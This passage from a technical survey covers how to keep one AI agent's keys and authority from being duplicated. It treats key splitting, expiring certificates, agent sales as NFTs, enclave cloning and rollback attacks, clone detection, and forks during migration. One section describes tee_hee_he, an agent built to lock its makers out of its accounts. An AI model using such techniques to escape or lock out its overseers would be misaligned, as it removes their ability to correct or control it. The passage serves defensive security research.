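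Replacing the data key protects only data written after the move. If the owner encrypts the same weights under a new key, A still has the weights it already held. B saves its new memories under the new key, so A cannot read them and gradually becomes an outdated version of the agent. A should erase its keys, but proving that it has done so is a separate problem.

An ordinary account on the Ethereum blockchain has one private key, which can't be replaced because the account's address is derived from it. The owner can only move the money to a new address, and anyone with the old key can still spend whatever later arrives at the old address. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the alternative, in which the account is a smart contract with its own rules about who may act. The owner can then change the key and keep the address.

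### Certificates that expire

An owner who can't rely on every service to process a cancellation can use credentials that soon expire. Companies already do this for ordinary programs with SPIFFE, a standard for naming running programs and giving them credentials, and SPIRE, the software that issues them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains how it works. When a program asks for a credential, a SPIRE process on the same machine checks the program's user ID, Kubernetes account and container image hash, as well as details of the cloud machine. If these match a registered entry, the program receives a certificate or token with a name of the form spiffe://trust-domain/path.

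A second instance of the agent with the same image and account matches the same entry, so it gets a credential too. SPIRE confirms that a program is of the right kind and in the right place, and it normally serves many identical programs. Otsuka and colleagues note that one agent configuration may run as thousands of such programs at once, and that nobody can enforce that an instance is unique without tying it to hardware. To limit authority to one instance, the issuer would also have to check a registry before issuing each certificate, as the key service does in step 4.

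An expiring certificate then works as a lease, though usually a much longer one. In C8s, certificates last hours, a program must attest again to renew, and a certificate can't be revoked before it expires. Suppose A's certificate lasts four hours and A renewed it an hour before the move. Any service that checks only the certificate will accept A for three more hours, compared with at most a minute under the 60-second lease. Shorter certificates require more frequent attestation, which the hardware can perform only at a limited rate, and a program has to stop if its issuer is down for longer than the certificate lasts.

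Anyone who copies a *bearer token* can use it. A proof-of-possession token also requires a private key to sign the details of each request, so a thief who intercepts only the token can't use it. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6 percent of organisations still run their agents on shared API keys, which have many holders from the start.

### Where to keep the signing key

So far B has generated its signing key in its own TEE and kept it there. Whether anyone can create a second holder then depends on B's code. In C8s, for example, the broker's signing key also originates inside protected memory, but when a new replica starts and presents a matching attestation, an existing replica encrypts the key to it. This is deliberate, because it keeps the broker available. An agent's code should have no such function, and the bank or its auditor has to read the code to be sure.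 If the code can't export the key, a second holder requires broken hardware, a dishonest chipmaker, or a clone of the running memory. The disadvantage is that a crash destroys the key.

The owner can instead leave the key with a signing service, which signs each order the agent sends. The service can stop signing for A as soon as the registry names B. It can also check a fencing token before every signature, which the bank can't do. The key stays where it is when the agent moves. But the agent needs a credential to identify itself to the service, and anyone who can copy or issue that credential, including the service's administrators, can create a second instance with the power to sign. Otsuka and colleagues describe vaults that keep passwords in the same way.

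The owner may not want to trust any single service, and can then split the key. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. To split a key k among n parties so that any t of them can rebuild it, the owner chooses random numbers a₁ to a₍t−1₎ and forms

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₍t−1₎x^(t−1),

calculating in a finite field. Party i receives f(i). Any t of these points determine the whole polynomial, and therefore f(0) = k. With only t − 1 points, every possible key fits equally well, so the parties learn nothing about k.

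Any t parties acting together can create a second holder. They needn't even be dishonest if t is small. Suppose n = 5 and t = 2. Parties 1 and 2 can send their shares to A while parties 3 and 4, cut off from them, send theirs to B. Each party has served only one machine, yet both machines have the key. As with votes in the registry, t must be more than half of n, so that any two groups of t overlap. The overlap has at least 2t − n members. If m of the parties might serve both machines on purpose, it has to contain an honest one, which requires

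2t − n > m.

With five parties and t = 4, uniqueness holds even if two parties are dishonest, but the owner cannot obtain the key if two are offline. Secrecy alone would require only t = 3 against two dishonest parties, so ensuring uniqueness as well means that fewer parties can be offline.

The parties also have to decide whether anyone gets the whole key. In *EigenAI* (2026), a system for verifiable AI outputs, the parties release their shares to any enclave that passes attestation, and the enclave rebuilds the complete key in its memory. It can then sign without them, and they can't take the key back. The alternative is *threshold signing*, in which t parties jointly compute each signature and nobody ever assembles the key. They can then cut A off by refusing to sign for it, but every payment requires a round of messages. For an agent that pays a few hundred invoices a day, this overhead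 seems small.

### An agent with sole control of its accounts

In 2024 people from Nous Research, an AI developer, and Flashbots, which works on blockchains, tried to give an agent accounts that its makers couldn't use. The agent, tee_hee_he, posted on X and could send and receive cryptocurrency on Ethereum. Keeping its makers out of the Ethereum account was simple because the program generated the private key inside a TEE and never released it.

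The X account was harder, because a password is only one of several ways to get into an account. The makers gave the program the login for an email account. The program checked that this account had no recovery options and changed its password to one generated in the TEE. It then logged in to X, changed the password there, replaced the linked email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all open sessions. Immediately after the password change, the hardware produced an attestation that included the account's name. Anyone who had read the published code could conclude that the program had locked its makers out.

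This is a good demonstration that a program can take over an account built for people, but its makers kept more control than the word "autonomous" suggests. They could still switch off the machine. The model ran elsewhere, through OpenRouter, which they had to trust to pass on its answers faithfully. X and the email provider could presumably still reset a password, and no attestation from the agent's machine can rule that out. After seven days the program printed the credentials to a log so that an administrator could recover the account. After that, both the program and the administrator could log in until one of them changed the password.

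### Selling an encrypted agent

A sale is a handover between parties who may not trust each other. *ERC-7857* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for selling AI agents as *NFTs*, blockchain tokens that each have one owner at a time. An ordinary NFT transfer changes the recorded owner. The buyer also needs the private data that make the agent useful, such as its model, memory and character description, and these shouldn't become public during the transfer.

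0G, the blockchain project behind the proposal, describes the transfer through a TEE. The seller sends the encrypted data and the key to the TEE, which decrypts the data and re-encrypts it with a new key. The TEE then encrypts the new key with the buyer's public key and outputs it with hash values. The blockchain checks the evidence and records the buyer as the new owner. The transfer could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

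The buyer can be confident of getting the right data, and the TEE's operator can't read them. But the seller started with the encrypted data and the key, and none of these steps removes either. The new key protects only the new file, so a seller who copied the old file before the sale can still open the copy with the old key and run the agent. The seller doesn't have to prove that the old copy is gone.

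So only the token passes exclusively to the buyer. The buyer gets sole authority only where services check the token's current owner before accepting the agent's actions, and should replace every password and signing key that came with the data. 0G also describes a clone function that creates a new token with the same data and leaves the original in place, so the standard clearly isn't meant to guarantee that only one copy of an agent exists.

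The proposal was still under review in a copy from December 2025. That was typical, since Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had become final.

### Deriving the weights from the key

All these designs keep the key and the weights as separate data. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, joins them by calculating the weights from the key. If sk is the agent's private key, its weights are

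W = HKDF(sk, label),

where HKDF is a standard function that stretches a short secret into as many random-looking bytes as one needs. At registration, the agent's computer gives the Solana blockchain its public key, a hash of W, and a zero-knowledge proof that both come from the same sk. For each later step it has to prove that it ran the network with weights matching that hash, starting from the state it had last committed to. It must also sign the new state with sk.

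Suzuki ran such an agent on Solana's test network for 2.36 days. The computer had to resume twice, and the blockchain rejected none of the agent's steps. He also attacked the agent with his own scripts. The program on the blockchain rejected a step when he swapped in different weights. When he submitted two competing steps from the same state, it accepted the first to arrive and rejected the other.

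That last result is the most relevant to duplication. Two instances with the same key can both run, but the blockchain accepts only one continuation of each state, so the recorded history can't fork. This comes from the signature and the ordering of steps, which would work with any weights. The link between key and weights is meant instead to stop the operator, who has the key, from quietly replacing the network.

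An agent with a single history can still have more than one key holder. Suzuki keeps the secret key sk unencrypted on one computer and says that anyone who copies it can seize the agent. In the basic version, the thief could perhaps even shut out the original instance. Each step starts from a hidden state, the blockchain stores only a hash of that state, and the inputs are private. If the thief takes one step with an input of their own choosing, the original instance no longer has the current state and can't prove the next step unless it guesses the input. Suzuki also acknowledges that someone can register the same key again under another program or on another blockchain and begin a separate history there.

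The method doesn't work for the agent in the example. Suzuki's network has 416 weights (1,664 bytes), which stay random because training would break their link to the key. A language model's 70 billion weights are useful only because they have been trained. Suzuki suggests that a language-based agent could instead sign a running record of its prompts and memories, while the model behind it remains replaceable. That record is close to what Zhao and Zhao count as the agent, but signing it would leave the weights as easy to copy as they are now.

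### Recovering a key without creating a second holder

If B's TEE crashes with the only copy of the payment key, the key is lost and the account may be too. A backup protects against this, but anyone who restores it also gets the key.

Phala (2025), a company that offers TEEs in the cloud, published a recovery design with Fairblock, which runs a network for joint decryption. A TEE creates the agent's key, encrypts it so that only a set minimum number of Fairblock's machines together can decrypt it, and submits the encrypted key to a smart contract at regular intervals. Each submission shows that the TEE is working. If the submissions stop for a set time, the contract allows a previously approved party to request recovery. Fairblock's machines then decrypt the key, which goes to a new TEE or another designated recipient.

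This works well if the first TEE has crashed. But if a cable has failed and A is still running behind it, the contract receives nothing from A, the approved party requests recovery, and B obtains the key. Once A reconnects, A and B can both sign with the same key, and no bank or blockchain can tell their signatures apart. Phala's description includes no step that stops A. Whoever runs A's network can also cut A off on purpose. The approved party still has to request recovery, so the danger is greatest if that party also controls the network, or if the recovered key goes to a recipient outside any TEE.

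Each submission could renew a lease. A would stop signing if it hadn't seen its latest submission recorded, and recovery would wait until A must have stopped. This is sound between honest machines if the wait allows for clock errors. It is less convincing when the host is hostile, because the host can deliberately suspend A after its last check and let it sign days later.

Restoring the agent's authority with a new signing key is safer than recovering the lost one. B generates a new key, and the contract that controls the account replaces A's public key with B's. If A was only unreachable, its old key no longer works when it returns. Replacing the key requires an account whose key can change, which excludes ordinary Ethereum accounts. Losing the data key, however, makes the agent's memories unreadable. The owner can keep a backup of the data key without endangering single authority, but anyone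 who obtains both the backup and the encrypted files can run a copy.

Somebody must approve the replacement, and the old key must not be able to do so. Suzuki makes this point about stolen keys. His agent cannot recover from a theft, and calculating a successor key from the old one wouldn't help, because the thief can do the same. He suggests fixing a separate recovery key at registration. This key should only be able to appoint a new signing key, and the owner can split it among several people.

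Whoever controls the recovery key can also replace a working agent. To guard against a mistaken recovery, the contract could wait a day before each replacement and let A cancel it with the current signing key. But a thief who has copied the signing key could also cancel every replacement, so the owner has to decide in advance whether a mistaken recovery or a stolen key is the greater danger.

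## Cloned and rolled-back enclaves

Sealing is a simpler way to keep B's payment key through a crash. The program on B seals the key to disk and opens the file when it restarts. This is safe if B's operator is honest. But a dishonest operator can start the program twice, and then both instances can open the file and sign payments.

Suppose from here on that B's operator is hostile and controls the operating system, the disk and the network, but can't get inside the processor. (A later section covers attackers who can.) The payment code runs in an SGX enclave, which also holds its key, and the language model runs outside the enclave.

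### What SGX prevents and what it allows

The operator can't copy the enclave while it is running, because the processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps its own record of which page belongs to which enclave. Briongos and colleagues explain that this prevents anyone from copying a page and assigning it to a second enclave. Another machine can't open the sealed file either.

But the operator can start the same program again on B, as many times as the machine's resources allow. All these instances have the same sealing key. If the owner checks one instance's attestation and sends it a secret, and that instance seals the secret to disk, the others can read it. Intel acknowledges that SGX has no mechanism to tell such enclaves apart.

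### How cloning differs from rollback

Suppose the owner lets the agent spend €1,000 a day, and the enclave enforces the limit. Two invoices arrive for €800 each. The enclave's state after each invoice depends on its previous state and the new input:

s₁ = F(s₀, i₁), s₂ = F(s₁, i₂),

where s₀ is the state with the full allowance, i₁ and i₂ are the invoices, and F is the enclave's program. An honest operator's enclave pays the first invoice, saves s₁ and refuses the second, because only €200 is left.

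In a rollback, the operator lets the enclave pay the first invoice, stops it, restores the file with s₀ and starts it again. The enclave has its full allowance again, so it computes F(s₀, i₂) and pays the second invoice too. In a cloning attack, the operator starts two enclaves from the file with s₀ and gives each a different invoice. One computes F(s₀, i₁), the other computes F(s₀, i₂), and both pay. Either way, the agent spends €1,600.

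A monotonic counter stops the rollback but not the cloning, because both enclaves open the file while its counter value is still current. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) points out that a fork requires the two enclaves to run at the same time, between two updates of the state. If the second enclave starts only after the first has saved s₁, it loads s₁ and there is no fork.

They demonstrated the problem on BI-SGX, an open-source system that computes on private data. Data owners send it encrypted items, and researchers ask it to run a calculation on the item with a given number. In the original version, the sealed data did not include that number, so the operating system could substitute any item for the one requested. Another research team proposed taking the number from a monotonic counter and sealing it with the data. Briongos and Soriente implemented this fix and then defeated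 it as follows, taking 7 as the counter's starting value:

1. The attacker starts two enclaves and gives each a different data item.
2. The first enclave raises the counter to 8, and the attacker pauses it.
3. The second enclave raises the counter to 9.
4. The attacker lets both continue. Each reads the counter, finds 9 and seals its own item as number 9.

When a researcher asks for item 9, the operating system can choose which of the two to supply. Briongos and Soriente synchronised the enclaves by hand, but existing tools can pause an enclave at a chosen instruction. BI-SGX's developers agreed to consider cloning in later releases.

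The attack works because raising the counter and reading it are separate steps. If a single operation raised the counter to 8 only when it still stood at 7, the slower enclave's attempt would fail, and that enclave could then stop. Even then, a clone could keep answering questions from its old state as long as it never tried to save.

An operator can also roll back the program instead of its data. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes an attacker who reinstalls an old enclave version that has a known flaw to access data sealed under that version. Its design, Keyfort, keeps a protected record of the latest version of each program. The record prevents two different versions from running together, but not two instances of the same version, so Keyfort handles cloning separately.

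### Seventy-two applications

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications from two curated lists and found that 14 were vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters to protect against rollback, and the other 11 had no protection against any kind of fork. The vulnerable applications fall into three classes.

| Class | What cloning lets the operator do | Vulnerable applications |
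|---|---|---|
| Databases that keep essential records only in working memory | Show two users different versions of the same database | 5 |
| Applications that seal their state to disk | Create several valid saved states and choose between them | 7 |
| Privacy proxies, which mix users' requests | Work out which user sent which request | 2 |

PrivaTube, a video service, illustrates the last class. Its proxy enclave receives encrypted requests from many viewers and passes them on together, so that the video server can't match them to people. A hostile operator can start one enclave per viewer. Each viewer checks the attestation and finds the correct code, but the operator now knows which viewer sent each request that leaves an enclave. PrivaTube's enclave saves nothing, so there is no state to roll back.

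Databases were the most vulnerable, at 9 of 14, and none of the seven machine-learning applications was vulnerable. Cloning helps an attacker when an enclave's next action depends on what it has already done. This is true of an AI agent with a memory and a spending limit, so in this respect such an agent is more like a database than like those seven applications.

In a partly manual review, Briongos and colleagues started from each project's written description and asked whether a clone would gain the attacker anything beyond disrupting the service. They excluded libraries and frameworks, and 55 of 148 projects that lacked proper documentation. Of the remaining 72, 42 had no complete open-source implementation, so the reviewers often had to judge the design without all the code. Many of the projects are research prototypes. The figure of about 20 percent is therefore good evidence that designers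 overlook cloning, but weak evidence of how many systems in commercial use are vulnerable.

### Detecting a clone through the processor's cache

CloneBuster, which Briongos and Soriente designed, lets an enclave check for clones of itself without outside help. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the machine share. The cache is divided into sets, and each set on their test machine holds 16 blocks of data. An enclave puts 12 blocks in each of certain sets and repeatedly times how long they take to read back. A clone has the same code, so it uses the same sets. Since a set can't hold all 24 blocks, the enclaves push out each other's data, and both measure slower reads.

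In general, if a set has W places and the owner allows N instances, each must fill m places, where

W / (N + 1) < m ≤ W / N.

With this choice, at most N instances fit at once. The operating system can influence which cache sets an enclave's data go to, but there are only 16 possibilities, so the enclave monitors all of them. Pausing one enclave doesn't hide it, because its data have already displaced the other's.

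The prototype added about 800 lines of code and slowed a suite of encryption programs by just under 5 percent on average. Its F1 score reached 0.99 even with a demanding program running in the background. This score accounts for both missed clones and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Even with such scores, CloneBuster can raise many false alarms. With no other program running, about 0.3 percent of observation windows of 256 readings produced a false alarm. A window takes about 31 microseconds on the test machine, so an enclave that monitored continuously would raise roughly 100 false alarms a second. CloneBuster therefore suits short critical steps, such as the time between raising a counter and saving a file, better than an agent that runs for months.

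An operating system can also trigger an alarm by filling the cache with junk, which stops the enclave but doesn't create a fork. Slowing down the thread that CloneBuster uses as a clock is more dangerous, because slow reads then look fast. Briongos and Soriente suggest a countermeasure, but the prototype doesn't include it. They also assume that the cloud provider truthfully reports the processor model and that the attacker has only taken over the operating system. In the example the operator is the attacker, so this assumption fails. CloneBuster also can't detect a clone on another machine, because the two machines share no cache.

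### Counters kept by a group of machines

Most designs rely on somebody outside the machine, partly because hardware counters work poorly. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) measured only 13 increments a second with SGX's own counters. According to *CVM-Store*, each use takes 60 to 250 milliseconds, and frequent use wears the counters out within days. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) adds that most platforms no longer support the counters.

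ROTE replaces the hardware counter with a group of enclaves on different machines. They keep the counters in memory, and a majority must take part in each read and write. Updating the counters doesn't wear out the hardware. *CRISP* (2024), a storage design for protected cloud programs, lists times of 1 to about 15 milliseconds for a group of four. But *CRISP* describes such services as too complex for wide use and models its own counter on a storage chip. *Trust Management as a Service* reports that ROTE's protection is considered less robust than a hardware counter's.

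The group is made of enclaves, so a hostile operator can clone it too. Suppose the operator controls all five machines of a counter group when it first starts, and launches two counter enclaves on each. This creates two complete groups, both running the right code. The operator connects the agent to one group and the agent's clone to the other. Each group finds a majority among its own members and confirms that its agent has the latest state. Majority voting doesn't help, because the two groups have no enclave in common.

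ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this. When the group starts, the administrator gives secret keys to one enclave on each machine, using a form of attestation that shows when two enclaves are on the same machine. An enclave without the keys can't join. The agent's owner therefore has to trust that the administrator did this properly, even if the administrator plays no part in the service afterwards.

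Narrator uses a blockchain in place of the administrator. Each new member computes a hash of its sealing key and looks for that hash on the blockchain. If the hash is already there, the enclave does not start. Otherwise, it writes the hash and joins. This detects two clones on one machine because they have the same sealing key and therefore the same hash. Wilde and colleagues point out that the check fails if the blockchain temporarily splits into two branches, because one clone can register on each.

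Briongos and Soriente suggest that members of ROTE or Narrator could run CloneBuster at start-up, which would make both the administrator and the blockchain unnecessary. Start-up is short, so false alarms would matter less, but the owner would again have to trust the provider to be honest about its processors.

Nimble keeps a named chain of hashes for each application, rather than just a number, and each entry depends on the previous one. The application sends its new state to a coordinator, which stores the state and replies only after three protected machines, called endorsers, have recorded the change. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) notes that Nimble, unlike ROTE, can replace members of the group, which any long-lived service needs. Somebody still has to establish which endorsers made up the genuine first group, since a second set running the same code would look equally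 genuine.

*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines, took three person-months to adapt to Nimble. The paper also reports that the adapted version saved changes in batches of 100, so an attacker could roll back writes that the application treated as permanent.

*TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) presents TEE-REX, a method for recovering data from other machines without trusted counters or permanent storage. Any number of the machines can be rolled back over time, as long as this doesn't happen too often. A hostile operator who controls every machine could exceed that limit, so the machines should belong to different operators.

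### Restoring a rolled-back disk

Rollbaccine protects the whole disk, so the owner doesn't have to change the application. It works below the file system, intercepting each write and sending an encrypted copy to a backup machine that also runs in a TEE. It keeps the hashes needed to check the disk in protected memory. After a crash, the restarted machine gets the hashes from the backup and replaces any part of its disk that doesn't match.

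Waiting for the backup after every write would be slow, so Rollbaccine waits only for the writes that programs already mark as having to survive a crash. It copies the rest in the background. In most of the tests by Chu and colleagues, it reduced speed by at most 19 percent. But a simulated mail server, which constantly makes writes that must survive a crash, lost 71 percent of its throughput.

The standard set-up has one backup, so the owner pays for two machines. If the operator attacks both, Rollbaccine still detects the rollback but can't restore the data, and the agent stops. Replicating the disk also doesn't correct a badly written application. If the agent pays an invoice before permanently recording the payment, the operator can crash B between the two steps, without rolling anything back, and the restarted agent will pay again.

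The operator can use a restart to clone a machine by pretending that B has crashed, waiting for the owner to start a replacement, and keeping the old instance running. To prevent this, the owner or a trusted third party gives each restarted machine a new identity, a separate service records which machines are current, and the recovery procedure cancels the old arrangement. Chu and colleagues use CCF, Microsoft's ledger software for TEEs, as that service. The owner therefore has to trust CCF's start-up, but one CCF service can serve many agents and is needed only during recovery.

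Under this design the old instance can no longer complete a permanent write, but it can still read from its own disk because reads don't involve the backup. It could therefore keep running for some time and use any key in its memory. The agent should permanently record its intention to pay before signing each order, so that an instance cut off from the backup can't reach the signing step.

### Using a ledger to prevent forks

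An enclave doesn't need its own counter if it ties its state to a ledger, a shared record that many machines keep in one agreed order. To see how well this works, Wilde and colleagues examined 29 designs that combine enclaves with blockchains. They found four techniques, and many designs use more than one.

| Technique | Designs using it | Effect on rollback | Effect on cloning | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
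| The enclave keeps no changing state | 16 | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it if results are random | The enclave can't remember anything |
| The enclave generates a new key pair at each start | 7 | None if the enclave saves its state | Prevents it if somebody records which key is valid | Keys need replacing after every crash |
| A fixed group of clients compares results | 2 | Prevents it | Doesn't prevent it if results are random | All clients must be online and trust one another |
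| The ledger puts the enclave's states in order | 21 | Prevents it | Prevents it unless results are random | The enclave can be no faster than the ledger |

In Twilight, a payment network, each enclave generates a fresh key pair when it starts and never saves it to disk. A contract on the blockchain records the public key. If a dishonest operator forwards one encrypted payment to two enclaves, only the enclave with the matching private key can open it. The tradeoff is that an enclave cannot recover after a crash. The owner of the agent on B faces the same choice between a sealed payment key, which every clone on B can read, and an unsealed one, which a crash destroys.

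*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) also relies on a fixed group of clients, but without a blockchain. The clients keep information about the latest state and use it to detect forks. The agent's owner and bank could do this together, but strangers who trade with the agent could not.

Enclaves use the ledger's order in three ways. Some rebuild their state after a restart by processing every past transaction again. This is unsuitable for most AI agents, because a language model that chooses words at random would not reproduce its earlier decisions. Others add the number of the latest block to each answer, and the client checks whether that number is current. The rest write a hash of each new state to the ledger, as Suzuki's agent does, so that each state has only one accepted successor. This third method would suit the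 payment agent. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, which is fast enough for a few hundred invoices a day but too slow for recording every step of the agent's reasoning.

A ledger protects an enclave only if the enclave can read the true ledger, and here the hostile operator controls the enclave's network connection. The enclave must reach at least one honest machine that has the ledger, or its clients must check the block number themselves. If the blockchain can split temporarily, the operator can show each clone a different branch. Clients can detect this if the enclave includes the block's hash in every answer.

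The most serious difficulty for a language model is that its results are random. An operator can start ten clones from the same ledger state, give each the same three supplier quotes and wait until one chooses the supplier the operator prefers. The ledger then receives one properly ordered decision and no sign of the other nine clones. Wilde and colleagues describe the same attack on enclaves that run lotteries. To prevent it, they combine the ledger with fresh keys, so that the ledger accepts a result only from the one instance whose key it registered beforehand.

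Five of the 29 designs were vulnerable to forks, and three of those were ready for use. On Phala's blockchain, an operator could run two instances of a contract and choose which would answer, including one with an outdated state. The Secret Network had a similar weakness. Ten randomly chooses who proposes the next batch of transactions, so an operator could improve their odds of being chosen by starting more enclaves. Wilde and colleagues reported the attacks to all three projects and suggested fixes.

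CCF avoids most of these problems because it runs the agreement protocol inside the enclaves. They can therefore track the current state of the ledger without relying on an outside party, and the record doesn't split. But this puts much more code in the enclave, and a mistake in any of it could let an attacker in.

### What carries over to confidential virtual machines

Most of this research concerns SGX, but new systems more often use confidential virtual machines. Wilde and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other TEEs, which have similar limitations. The distinction between rollback and cloning applies to those TEEs too, because it doesn't depend on how the processor protects memory. The count of 14 in 72 describes particular SGX applications, so it can't be carried over to other TEEs.

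Attestation reveals less about a confidential virtual machine than about an SGX enclave. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of these machines in public clouds, AMD's measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, the first code to load, so two machines that run different programs can have the same measurement.

SGX blocks clones on other machines but allows them on the same one. In CVM-Store, every start requires the disk key from the owner, so a second instance can't open the disk without requesting the key, wherever it runs. This covers the same-machine clones that SGX allows, but the chip no longer blocks clones on other machines, and a key service that answers two requests creates a clone itself. Moving a virtual machine while it runs can create forks in another way, which the next section covers.

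Confidential virtual machines have no built-in monotonic counter, so they need an outside service to detect rollback. CVM-Store limits the delay by raising the counter once per group of changes. A crash can then undo the latest group, or two groups if the program continues without waiting for the counter. The owner can set the interval between counter updates from 1 to 281 milliseconds. A payment agent should wait for the counter update before sending each order, because a crash could otherwise erase its record of a payment the bank has already processed.

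Of the defences described here, Rollbaccine already runs on confidential virtual machines with AMD processors. CloneBuster would need new work to run on them. Briongos and Soriente tested it on one Intel processor, using enclaves that had information about the processor's cache layout. It also can't detect clones on other machines, which a key service with weak checks would allow.

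## Moving a protected program to another machine

The protections that keep an enclave's secrets inside machine A also make it hard to move the enclave to machine B. B can't read A's protected memory or open the files that A has sealed, and A's monotonic counters are tied to A's hardware. In 2017 Gu and colleagues moved the memory using a library inside the enclave. The library halts the enclave's work and encrypts its memory for an identical enclave on B, which continues from the same point. But the counters stay on A, and *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues, 2018) showed that a hostile operator can use them to run the program on both machines.

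### How a move can create a fork

The payment enclave has a limit of €1,000 a day and seals its key and remaining allowance together with a counter value. Applied to this enclave, Alder and colleagues' attack works as follows.

| Step | Counter on A | Counter on B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enclave on A raises its counter and saves its state, with €1,000 left | 1 | None | The file contains the number 1 |
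| The operator restarts the enclave on A from this file | 1 | None | The numbers match, so it runs |
| The operator moves the running enclave to B | 1 | None | The enclave continues on B |
| The enclave on B pays €800 and saves its state several times | 1 | Rises with each save | The newest files are on B |
| The operator restarts the old program on A from the first file | 1 | Unchanged | The numbers still match, so it runs again |

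The enclave on B has €200 left and the one on A has €1,000. Both have the payment key, so together they can spend €2,000 in a day. The operator can wait for weeks, unlike when cloning on one machine, because nothing on B raises the counter on A.

Gu and colleagues' library tries to stop the old enclave from continuing by setting a flag that holds all of its threads in an endless loop. If the flag exists only in memory, restarting the program clears it. If the library saves the flag permanently, the enclave can never return to machine A, because a legitimate return looks the same as a fork. Cloud companies that move programs off a machine for maintenance usually want to move them back.

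An operator can also use a move to roll the enclave back to an earlier state. This works only if both machines can open the enclave's saved files, for instance because the enclave gets its encryption key from an outside key service. Suppose the enclave has saved its state four times on A, so A's counter is at 4, and the operator has kept the first file. After the move, B has no counter for this enclave. The next time the enclave saves, it creates one and raises it to 1. The operator then restarts the enclave with the first file from A. The enclave accepts it because the file also contains the number 1.

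Alder and colleagues worked out these attacks for two published systems, one of which, Teechan, passes payments between enclaves. Teechan used counters correctly and was secure as long as it stayed on one machine.

### Deleting the old counters first

Their remedy has two parts. The developer adds a *migration library* to the enclave, and each machine runs a separate *migration enclave* that handles all moves to and from it. A move takes these steps:

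1. The application tells the library that it is about to move. The library sets a flag in its saved data and blocks further work.
2. The library orders A's hardware to delete the enclave's counters, and waits until the hardware reports success.
3. The library checks that it is talking to the genuine migration enclave on A, then sends it the counter values and the key that protects the enclave's files.
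4. The migration enclaves on A and B attest to each other. Each checks that the other runs the same code and belongs to the same cloud provider.
5. A's migration enclave sends the data to B's, which passes them only to an enclave with exactly the same measurement as the original.
6. The library on B installs the key and the counter values and returns a confirmation. A's migration enclave then deletes its copy of the data.

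The library can't set B's counter to the old value directly, and raising it one step at a time would be slow. It stores the old value as an offset instead:

effective value = offset + value of the hardware counter.

If the counter on machine A was at 4, the offset on machine B is 4 and B's new hardware counter starts at 0. The next save raises B's counter to 1, so the effective value, which is the offset plus the counter, becomes 5. On a later move, the library sends the effective value, which becomes the offset on the next machine.

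The deletion in step 2 stops the operator from getting around the flag from step 1 by restoring an older copy of the library's data in which the flag isn't set. The old data refer to a counter that no longer exists, and SGX never reissues a deleted counter's identifier, so the library on A gets an error whichever copy the operator supplies. The enclave can still return to A later, because it gets new counters when it does. This removes the choice that Gu and colleagues' flag forced on the operator.

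Alder and colleagues ran each operation 1,000 times. Raising a counter took 12.3 percent longer than with Intel's own function, but there was no measurable slowdown in reading one. Sealing was slightly faster because the library already had its key in memory. Moving the enclave added 0.47 seconds to the time needed to transfer the virtual machine containing it. The library has 940 lines of code and the migration enclave has 217, so an auditor could read both in full.

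The owner has to trust whoever sets up the migration enclaves, because that person gives the enclaves their credentials in step 4. The design also needs SGX's hardware counters, which most platforms have since dropped. An enclave could use a counter service such as ROTE instead. The counters would then stay where they are, but the enclave would have to move the keys it uses to identify itself to the service, and those keys would need the same care.

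Deleting the counters first also risks losing the only instance. If A loses power after step 2 but before B has received the data, the counters are gone, and so is the only copy of their values, which was in A's memory. The enclave can then no longer use the files on A.

### When the confirmation never arrives

Suppose B receives the data in step 6 and starts the agent, but the network loses the confirmation. A's migration enclave then still has the key and counter values. According to Alder and colleagues, it keeps them until someone resolves the error or selects another destination.

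If the operator selects machine C, A's migration enclave attests C's migration enclave and sends it the same data again. C creates its own counter, applies the same offset and starts the agent. B and C now both run the agent from the same state, and deleting A's counters does not prevent this. The operator controls the network in this threat model, so they could cause this deliberately by discarding B's confirmation.

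Alder and colleagues state that the migration enclave sends the data to only one destination. That rules out the fork only if "one" means the first machine that may have received the data, and then the design must drop the option of choosing another destination. The design has no step to establish whether B has started. This is the limit that the generals' problem places on handovers, and attestation doesn't remove it, because A can be certain that B runs the right code and still not know which messages B has received. A safe version would let A try C only after B's migration enclave had signed a statement that it had given up the move and would refuse the data in future. If B never answered, the agent would stay off.

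### TALOS and its local registries

*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) describes TALOS, a system that tries to prevent duplicates by having each machine keep a registry. TALOS is meant to let programs, including AI agents, move between cloud servers and smaller devices that belong to different organisations, without relying on a central service.

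The machines need a trusted *orchestrator* at the beginning. It enrols each machine once, checks its migration software and signs a certificate for its public key. It also supplies a graph of the system calls (requests to the operating system) that each program should make while it reloads its state. After enrolment, the machines arrange moves among themselves.

B starts a move by sending A a signed request for the enclave with a given measurement. A checks B's certificate and looks in its own registry to confirm that the enclave is active there. It then suspends the enclave and sends its encrypted state to B, along with a nonce. B loads the state, starts the program and watches what it does. From this, B calculates

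S = H( program symbols, memory layout, system-call graph ),

proof = HMAC( S and the nonce, shared secret ),

where H is a hash function and HMAC is a hash that only someone with the shared secret can compute. B records the enclave as active in B's registry and returns the proof. A computes the same value from what it expects and compares the two. If they match, A ends the suspended original and marks it as moved. If they don't, A abandons the move.

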